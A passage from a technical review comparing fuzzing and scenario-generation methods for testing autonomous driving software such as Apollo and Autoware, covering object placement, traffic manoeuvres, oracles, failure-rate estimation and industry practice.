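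The other version rewards a scene for activating parts of Apollo's neural networks that the previous scene didn't. This requires access to the networks' internals and slows the simulation to a fifth of its normal speed. It also led to a different set of scenes, and the researchers conclude that activating more of a network doesn't lead to more missed obstacles.

In the 300 runs that combined camera and LiDAR data under this second version, Apollo detected a median of 60% of obstacles, so in half of the runs it missed at least 40%. (The paper gives 60% for this last figure, which seems to confuse the share detected with the share missed.) The median detection rate was 80% for vehicles but only 30% for pedestrians. The study has no comparison with random changes, so it is unclear how much either kind of guidance helped.

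The researchers then selected scenes with many errors close to the car's path and ran them for up to 45 seconds. They describe eight collisions, one unnecessary stop and four drives that ended in the wrong place. These add up to 13, but they report a total of 11 runs, perhaps because some runs had more than one problem. In one case, Apollo hit a deer it never detected. In another, it detected a pedestrian less than half the time during the four seconds before the crash. Detection became reliable only half a second before impact, when it was too late to stop.

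Poor planning decisions made some of these perception failures worse. For example, Apollo sometimes detected a pedestrian late and slowed down, but then followed the pedestrian instead of waiting, which took the car into the wrong lane.

TrashFuzz could not use SimsV's score unchanged, because Apollo ignored the trees in the TrashFuzz experiment, and each tree added to the roadside would count as another missed object. A score for roadside objects would have to exclude such harmless errors.

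### Does object placement need fewer assumptions?

Sun and colleagues argue that their approach needs fewer assumptions than earlier attacks. Whether this is true depends on what the attacker or tester has to know, make and control. The table compares the main methods.

| Method | What changes | What the tester needs | What counts as a failure | Complete drives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrashFuzz | Layout of ordinary objects | Perception outputs and vehicle data | A broken traffic law | Yes, in simulation |
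| PlanFuzz | Objects and road users that a driver would ignore | Planner's source code | A needless stop or abandoned manoeuvre | Only in follow-up cases |
| Vehicle camouflage | Pattern on a vehicle | Internals of the detection model | Hard braking | No, recorded scenes |
| Walking pedestrians | Pictures on clothing | A similar detection model and some camera details | A stop for a sign that isn't there | Yes, in simulation |
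| Semantic image fuzzing | Cars and people in photographs | Annotated photographs | Output that differs from the edited annotation | No |
| TigAug | Weather, camera effects and traffic lights in photographs | Labelled photographs | Output that doesn't change as expected | No |
| SimsV | Road users | Perception outputs or neural-network activity | Missed or invented obstacles, then dangerous driving | Yes, in simulation |

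The claim is strongest for equipment, because TrashFuzz needs no printed pattern or specially shaped object, and no laser or false GPS signal of the kind used in other traffic-light attacks. It also requires less knowledge of the software than the camouflage of Ju and colleagues, which relies on knowing the internals of a detection model.

However, unlike some of the other methods, TrashFuzz has to run the target driving system hundreds of times and read its perception outputs. An attacker trying to fool a commercial car whose driving system they couldn't access would have to find a layout on a similar system and hope that it also worked on the car. The unaltered flower picture required no access to any driving system.

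An attacker also has to reproduce the layout on a real street. The traffic-light errors in Apollo depended on a few objects at particular positions, but Sun and colleagues don't report how precise those positions have to be. If moving a bin by 10 centimetres makes a false green disappear, an attacker would have to place the bin very accurately. A tester could measure this by shifting each bin by 10, 20 and 50 centimetres and repeating the drive. The planning fault in Apollo 5.0 requires less precise placement, because it comes from a fixed margin and would affect any sufficiently narrow lane.

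TrashFuzz makes fewer assumptions than attacks that use special equipment or knowledge of a model's internals, but not fewer than every earlier method. PlanFuzz also uses ordinary objects, and although it needs source code to find faults, an attacker can exploit them without it.

Developers of a driving system have all the necessary access, so the faults a method can find matter more to them. TrashFuzz doesn't change the weather or the camera's exposure, so it won't reveal that a model misreads traffic lights in fog. It adds no pedestrians or deer that Apollo might miss, and it can't find the worst pattern that someone might paint on a van. PlanFuzz can isolate a planning fault that TrashFuzz might record without identifying its cause.

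PlanFuzz could not detect that Apollo mistakes a bin for a pedestrian, because it gives the planner the true type and position of each object. Image tests could detect that mistake, but not show whether it lasts long enough to keep a car waiting at a green light. SimsV could track its consequences, but it doesn't check traffic-light colours or vary roadside objects. Of these methods, only TrashFuzz tests whether an ordinary layout of bins and benches can lead a car to break a traffic law.

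These methods can also be combined. If a TrashFuzz layout causes Apollo to detect a red light as green, a tester could paste similar bins into photographs of real red lights, at the same positions relative to the light, and run Apollo's traffic-light networks on the edited images. If the networks classify those lights as green too, the simulator's graphics are unlikely to be the cause. If they classify them as red every time, the next things to check are the rendering, the choice of light and the timing of the messages.

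## Generating scenarios by changing traffic or by learned models

TrashFuzz changes only stationary objects. Most other scenario generators use traffic-behaviour search, which changes how nearby vehicles and pedestrians move. They can find failures that no arrangement of bins would cause, such as a crash with a car that cuts in. They could also find a misread traffic light, but only if the driving system recognizes its surroundings from sensor data and the oracle checks for red-light violations.

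### AV-Fuzzer's search over manoeuvres

*AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested Apollo 3.5 in LGSVL by changing the manoeuvres of the vehicles around it. This early tool is now mainly of historical interest, although later researchers still use it as a baseline.

In AV-Fuzzer, a vehicle can follow its lane, change lanes, or speed up or slow down towards a target speed of up to 41 m/s (148 km/h). A scenario lists each vehicle's manoeuvres in order. Kim and colleagues examined AV-Fuzzer's code to compare it with their own tool, DriveFuzz. They report that AV-Fuzzer controls two vehicles with fixed starting positions and divides each drive into five periods. In each period, each vehicle gets a target speed and one of three directions: straight on, left lane or right lane. With two values per vehicle in each period, a scenario has 20 values, the same number that TrashFuzz uses for five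 roadside objects.

Li and colleagues call their objective the safety potential:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop under the hardest comfortable braking. In one crash, Apollo was doing 41 km/h and began to brake 7.3 metres behind a vehicle that had stopped abruptly. If comfortable braking means 3 m/s², the car would need 21.6 metres to stop, so δ = 7.3 − 21.6 = −14.3 metres. The researchers estimated that Apollo needed at least 8.75 metres, which implies much harder braking but is still more than the 7.3 metres available. A car can sometimes avoid a crash by braking harder than is comfortable, so a negative δ may only indicate a near miss. The program calculates δ four times per second, along and across the direction of travel, and scores the drive by the lowest value.

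A genetic algorithm then looks for scenarios with lower values. Mutation replaces one manoeuvre, and crossover swaps a vehicle, with all its manoeuvres, between two scenarios. When a scenario comes close to a crash, the program pauses this search and starts a local one. It fills a new population with copies of the scenario, mutates them at twice the usual rate for five generations, and returns the best result to the main population. Li and colleagues credit the local search with making the tool about 1.8 times faster at finding each crash.

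The main search can also get stuck. If the score is no better than the average of the last five generations, the program generates 1,000 random scenarios. It then restarts from the ones whose planned trajectories differ most from those it has already tried, which it can determine without running a simulation.

The researchers gave the tool ten hours on a freeway and ten in a city. A run took 3.6 minutes on average, so this was about 330 runs. It found 13 crashes, compared with one for random manoeuvres, and the researchers sorted them by cause into five types:

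- A vehicle overtakes and cuts in, and Apollo doesn't slow down early enough.
- Apollo plans one long curve around two slow vehicles, stays between lanes when the first speeds up, and hits the second.
- A slow vehicle drifts into Apollo's lane. In one case, Apollo put its speed at zero when it was 4.56 m/s.
- The vehicle ahead hits a stationary one and stops instantly.
- Two vehicles drive side by side, and Apollo reports them as a single vehicle in the next lane.

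Another 180 hours produced 46 more crashes but no new type. The researchers take this as a sign that the search was saturated. But the tool searched only two roads and a few kinds of manoeuvre, so Apollo may have had many other faults.

### Later tools change one part of the loop

Later tools kept the cycle of mutating, simulating and scoring, but improved different parts of it. Zhong, Kaiser and Ray (2021), in *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles*, worked on the choice of candidates. Their tool, AutoFuzz, repeats four steps:

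1. Generate candidate scenarios and discard any that are too similar to violations already found.
2. Use a small neural network, trained on the earlier runs, to estimate how likely each candidate is to cause a violation, and keep the most promising.
3. If the estimate for a kept candidate is fairly low, use the network's gradient to change the scenario so that the estimate rises, within the limits that the user has set.
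4. Simulate the scenarios and retrain the network with the results.

The gradient comes from AutoFuzz's own network, so the driving system remains a black box. The extra work adds little time, because generating a whole batch of candidates takes about ten seconds, while each simulation run takes about forty seconds.

In four kinds of CARLA scenario, AutoFuzz found 10% to 39% more distinct violations than the best competing method. With Apollo 6.0 in LGSVL, it found 76 in 240 runs, compared with 51 for the next best method and 16 for AV-Fuzzer.

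One of their examples shows why such violations are hard to find. A car ahead of the ego vehicle hides a pedestrian crossing the road. If that car moves at 3 m/s, the ego vehicle hits the pedestrian. At 4 m/s, the ego vehicle detects the pedestrian earlier and stops. At 2 m/s, it detects the pedestrian late but is going slowly enough to stop. A search that tried only 2 and 4 m/s would find two safe drives, which give little reason to try 3 m/s.

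DriveFuzz changes the feedback. It starts from a score of zero and subtracts a point for each simulation frame in which the car accelerates or brakes at 0.6 g or more, turns too hard, or skids. It also subtracts c / md, where md is the car's smallest distance to another road user and c is a coefficient the tester chooses. At 20 frames per second, one second of hard braking would subtract 20 points. Passing a pedestrian at half a metre would subtract only 2 points if c is 1, so the choice of c strongly affects which scenarios the search favours.

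In each cycle, the program adds a vehicle, a pedestrian or a puddle, tries several variants, and keeps the one that causes the worst driving. This can reveal failures that involve no other road user. In a test of Behavior Agent, CARLA's built-in driving system, a puddle made the wheels spin while the controller kept commanding more power, and the car lurched out of control when it reached dry road. AV-Fuzzer's distance-based score does not guide the search towards such a failure.

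Kim and colleagues found 34 faults, 33 of them new: 17 in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent and three in the simulator. They argue that AV-Fuzzer would miss 26 of the 34, but they base this on its code and design, not on running it.

LawBreaker, whose violation goals TrashFuzz later adopted, changes the oracle to traffic laws. Sun and colleagues originally tested it on Apollo, with four or five other vehicles at a T-junction, at a larger intersection and on a road with slow traffic to overtake. Apollo 6.0 broke 14 laws and Apollo 5.0 broke 12. The tests also produced 96 accidents with version 6.0 and 77 with version 5.0. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer version's learned decision-making, which made it drive more aggressively.

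A test that checked only for collisions would have missed some of the violations. In one, Apollo hesitated at a yellow light and then crossed on red.

BehAVExplor, published in 2023, groups drives by how the ego vehicle behaved over time and keeps a scenario that leads to a new kind of behaviour. AutoFuzz instead compares the scenarios themselves, so it distinguishes two quite different traffic patterns even if both make the car brake gently and stop. Comparing behaviour, which would treat those patterns as much the same, could help placement fuzzing, where moving a tree that Apollo ignores changes the scenario without changing the drive.

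### Moving and static objects together

Some failures happen only when both a roadside object and a moving road user are present. For example, a large bin might hide a pedestrian until the car is too close to stop. TrashFuzz could move the bin but not the pedestrian, and AV-Fuzzer could not move either of them.

Dynasto, presented at ICST 2026, optimises static and dynamic parameters together and checks that the resulting scenarios are valid. Older tools also combine both kinds to some extent. AutoFuzz can add debris or a bus stop, and LawBreaker can put an obstacle anywhere, such as a meteorite on a pedestrian crossing.

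Validity is harder to define when objects move, because it is easy to create a crash that no driver could avoid. If a pedestrian steps out two metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, we learn nothing about the software from the crash. DriveFuzz reduces this problem by keeping road users a few metres apart at the start and limiting their speed, for example to 20 mph for vehicles and 6 mph for pedestrians. TrashFuzz's placement rules have no equivalent limits because objects such as bins do not move.

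A joint search also covers more possibilities. If TrashFuzz separately tested changes to each of five objects and each of AV-Fuzzer's ten manoeuvre slots, a round would take 16 runs instead of six, so 620 runs would allow only 38 rounds.

### From finding failures to estimating how often they happen

None of these searches can measure how often a car would fail in ordinary traffic, though methods that track the probability of each behaviour come closer.

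Testers can use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program controls the traffic and earns a reward whenever the driving system fails. If that is the only reward, it may learn to ram the car being tested, so adaptive stress testing also penalizes unlikely behaviour. For example, the program should prefer a crash that requires a cut-in seen once in 1,000 encounters to one that requires a manoeuvre seen once in 100,000.

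Li and colleagues used a version of this method as a baseline. It found five crashes in 20 hours, and only two of the five types after 200 hours. They explain that reinforcement learning needs to encounter similar situations repeatedly, which rarely happens in a detailed simulation. But the method is also designed to find the most likely failure rather than many types, so counting types is not the fairest way to judge it.

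To estimate how often the system fails, rather than just find its most likely failure, the tester needs a naturalistic traffic model, which is built from recorded driving and gives the probability of each behaviour. Sun and colleagues cite NADE, a 2021 model that generates scenarios that are both natural and critical. Its vehicles mostly drive normally and make dangerous moves only at selected moments.

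Because dangerous moves are rare, testing with their natural frequency would waste most of the runs. The tester can make them more common and correct for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ fᵢ × pᵢ / qᵢ

N is the number of runs. For run i, fᵢ is 1 if the car crashed and 0 otherwise, pᵢ is the probability of the traffic behaviour in real driving, and qᵢ is its probability in the test. With invented numbers:

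| Encounter | Real probability | Test probability | Weight (p / q) | Runs | Crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous cut-in | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 500 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 1.9998 | 500 | 0 |

The car crashed in 10% of the runs, but the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00002, or one crash in 50,000 encounters. If the tester had used real probabilities throughout, 1,000 runs would have had a 98% chance of showing no crash.

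The estimate is very sensitive to crashes in ordinary encounters, where the weights are large. A single such crash would add about 0.002 to the estimated rate and make it a hundred times higher. 500 ordinary runs without a crash can't rule out a crash rate of 0.6% in such encounters, so the estimate of one in 50,000 depends on good evidence from elsewhere that ordinary driving is safe.

A genetic algorithm doesn't provide the numbers for this correction. It chooses each scenario based on how earlier ones turned out, so its share of crashes mainly reflects how well the search works. AV-Fuzzer's 13 crashes in about 330 runs don't mean that Apollo crashes in 4% of drives. For TrashFuzz, p is also missing, because nobody has measured how often each layout of bins occurs. With such measurements, a tester could draw layouts with known probabilities instead of following the largest difference quotient.

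### Language models and diffusion models

A language model can turn a sentence such as "a cyclist appears from behind a row of bins at a green light" into a scenario file for a simulator. It can draw on written knowledge about accidents, so the tester doesn't have to list every parameter in advance. But the file may put the cyclist inside a wall, or run correctly and show something different from the description. A grammar like AutoFuzz's could catch the first error, but someone has to compare the simulation with the sentence to catch the second.

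Liao and colleagues derived seven demands from their survey of testers, including better test cases from language models and a more reliable combination of text and images. These two demands suggest that testers don't yet consider the output dependable.

Diffusion models start with random noise and remove it step by step until the result resembles their training data, which can be vehicle trajectories or camera images. A tester can guide this process towards a goal, such as a smaller gap between two vehicles. The training data help keep the traffic plausible, but strong guidance moves it away from normal driving. The model also doesn't automatically provide the probabilities needed to estimate a failure rate.

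*From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such methods from 2025. It classifies two, CADiffusion and SafeMVDrive, as based on generative models. A third, *Driving in Corner Case*, produces adversarial images from a real traffic scene and a text prompt.

The type of output determines what a generator can test. Generated trajectories test perception only if a simulator renders the scene and the driving system has to interpret the images. Generated images test perception directly, but the correct answer is less certain than in a simulator. If the generator produces a blurred traffic light and the driving system classifies it as green, a person may have to decide which colour is correct. The test is also open-loop unless the images change in response to the car's movements.

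### Which experiments tested perception

Many researchers bypass the cameras and give the driving system the true type and position of every object. A bin then can't hide a pedestrian, because the system receives the pedestrian's position anyway. If the system also receives the true state of each traffic light, it can't misread a red light.

AV-Fuzzer did test perception, since Apollo 3.5 received simulated camera and LiDAR data. The crash in which Apollo reported two vehicles as one was a perception failure, similar to Apollo 7.0 merging neighbouring bins. But the oracle only registered crashes, so a car that ran a red light without hitting anything would have passed.

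LawBreaker's traffic experiments gave Apollo true obstacle data, yet Apollo broke the same number of laws on each subject, including six on traffic lights, as it did when Sun and colleagues later used the same algorithm to place roadside objects. The two studies used different versions of Apollo, and the individual laws broken may differ. But Apollo can evidently break this range of laws without misclassifying any object, so a broken law is weak evidence of a misperception.

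DriveFuzz ran Autoware on simulated sensor data. Of its 17 new Autoware faults, one was in sensing and six in perception. Two of them are close to the subject of placement fuzzing:

- Autoware detected traffic lights but failed to label them, so the car didn't respond to them. This is a software error that could occur at any junction with lights, in any weather. The car ignores a red light instead of reading it as green.
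- When Autoware combined LiDAR and camera data, it missed objects on the road that were less than about 50 centimetres tall.

Zhong and colleagues report that one of CARLA's standard controllers gets the true positions of objects. Behavior Agent, another standard controller, probably does too, so we can learn little from its faults about how well a driving system interprets sensor data.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether DriveFuzz's oracles detected deliberately introduced errors, a check that the TrashFuzz study lacks. They switched off traffic-light detection, for example, and ran 100 scenarios. The oracles missed only four lane violations, which a known simulator problem hid. Sun and colleagues could test their red-light formula in the same way, by forcing Apollo to report green at a red light and checking whether the formula registers a violation.

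AutoFuzz covers both situations. One of the systems it tests drives from camera images, and two simpler controllers receive the true states of other road users. In the same kind of scenario, with 700 runs each, AutoFuzz found 575 distinct violations for the camera-based system and 80 and 70 for the other two. Perception probably accounts for some of this gap, but the camera-based system also learned to drive by imitating one of the controllers and may have copied it imperfectly.

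The Apollo 6.0 runs relied mostly on LiDAR. In one crash, Apollo detected a pedestrian too late. In another, it tracked a truck reliably but planned its speed badly. AutoFuzz checks only for collisions and for the car leaving the road or its lane, so it does not detect when the car runs a red light.

BehAVExplor's measure of behaviour, reinforcement learning, naturalistic traffic models and joint searches over static and moving objects can all work with either sensor data or true object data. Whether their results are evidence about perception therefore depends on which kind of data the driving system received. The AV-Fuzzer, LawBreaker, DriveFuzz and AutoFuzz papers describe no faults in which a red light was reported as green.

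### How the methods compare

| Method | What it varies | Objective | Search | Oracle | Realism constraint | Failures it can reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrashFuzz | Static roadside objects | Closeness to breaking traffic laws | One object at a time, guided by difference quotients | Traffic laws | Twelve placement rules | Misread objects and lights; bad planning around static objects |
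| AV-Fuzzer | Speeds and lane changes of two vehicles | Lowest safety potential | Genetic algorithm, local search, restarts | Collisions where the car is at fault | Manoeuvres that the simulator supports | Crashes with moving vehicles |
| LawBreaker | Traffic, pedestrians, obstacles, weather, time | Closeness to breaking traffic laws | Genetic algorithm | Traffic laws | Permitted positions and values | Bad decisions despite true obstacle data |
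| DriveFuzz | Route, traffic, pedestrians, weather, puddles | Worst driving quality | Adds elements and keeps the worst drive | Collisions, infractions, immobility | Minimum distances and maximum speeds | Faults anywhere from sensing to control |
| AutoFuzz | Traffic, pedestrians, static objects, weather | Closeness to a collision or to leaving the road, and severity | Genetic algorithm with a neural network | Collisions, leaving the road or lane | Grammar and user's limits | Crashes and poor lane-keeping |
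| Naturalistic traffic model | Behaviour of surrounding vehicles | Frequency of failures | Sampling with known probabilities | Usually collisions | Frequencies from recorded driving | Failures in traffic, with an estimated rate |

The last column depends on the experiment as well as the method. LawBreaker's row, for example, describes the original traffic experiments. The same algorithm can find misperceptions if the driving system uses its own sensors, as it did in the comparison with TrashFuzz.

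DriveFuzz and TrashFuzz overlap more than you would expect from their inputs. In one Autoware fault, the car hits an obstacle beside a turn because both perception and planning treat the car as a point without width. Kim and colleagues moved the obstacle and repeated the drive, and found that the fault appears only when the obstacle is between 14.6 and 15.26 metres from the car's starting position, a range of 66 centimetres.

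### Why the counts can't be ranked

AutoFuzz found 725 violations across three driving systems, DriveFuzz found 33 new faults, TrashFuzz caused violations of 15 laws, and AV-Fuzzer found five types of crash. These numbers can't be used to rank the tools, because each counts something different. AV-Fuzzer's types are groups of crashes with similar causes, and DriveFuzz's faults are root causes that people identified by analysing the recordings. AutoFuzz counts scenarios whose inputs differ by a set amount, so dozens of its violations could come from a single fault. TrashFuzz counts a law as broken after one illegal drive, whatever the cause.

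The definition of a distinct violation can completely change the count. AutoFuzz treats two violations as distinct if a minimum share of their parameters differs, and a numerical parameter counts as different only if the gap between its values exceeds a threshold. When Zhong and colleagues tightened both thresholds in otherwise identical experiments, AutoFuzz's count fell from 175 to 0.

Such a definition can also favour one kind of search. AV-Fuzzer's local search is designed to make close variants of a dangerous scenario, but AutoFuzz's measure counts close variants only once. This helps explain why AV-Fuzzer scored 16 and AutoFuzz scored 76 on Apollo 6.0. Zhong and colleagues also attribute the gap to AV-Fuzzer's low mutation rate and its restarts from similar scenarios. Counting separate causes instead might have produced a smaller gap.

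The set-ups differ too. AV-Fuzzer used about 330 runs with Apollo 3.5, while TrashFuzz used 620 per trial with Apollo 7.0 on different roads. A fair ranking would need the same software, roads and number of runs, and someone to sort the failures by cause without knowing which tool found them.

### What industry uses

In 2020, Li and colleagues described a common practice in which a person specifies how surrounding vehicles should move and watches how the driving system reacts. There is little published evidence about current practice. Song and colleagues note that researchers rarely report how companies test and rarely check whether academic methods work for those companies.

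Their own review involved 21 practitioners at one long-established car company. A small group proposed 12 open questions, and five practitioners rated each out of five. The two highest-rated questions, at 4.40 each, were how a driving system's architecture (modular or end-to-end) affects testing and how to argue that the testing of an end-to-end system is complete. The credibility of simulation scored 4.20. How to handle infinitely many possible scenarios scored only 3.20, although most scenario generators address that problem.

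The researchers then searched for work on the top two questions and selected 17 of 1,389 papers. Sixteen are about generating critical scenarios, and only one is about completeness. Of the 16 methods, eight (including AutoFuzz) use search, four use reinforcement learning, two use generative models and two make adversarial changes to the input.

These figures show what academics offer, not what the company uses. The review also included only papers on end-to-end systems, so the absence of AV-Fuzzer, DriveFuzz and TrashFuzz doesn't mean companies have rejected them.

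CoCoMagic, a 2025 tool, searches for scenarios in which a new version of a driving system behaves worse than the old one. The practitioners did say it could support regression testing, which checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. Placement fuzzing could serve the same purpose. A company could save every layout that has caused a false green and replay each one several times after an update, which would take far fewer runs than a new search.
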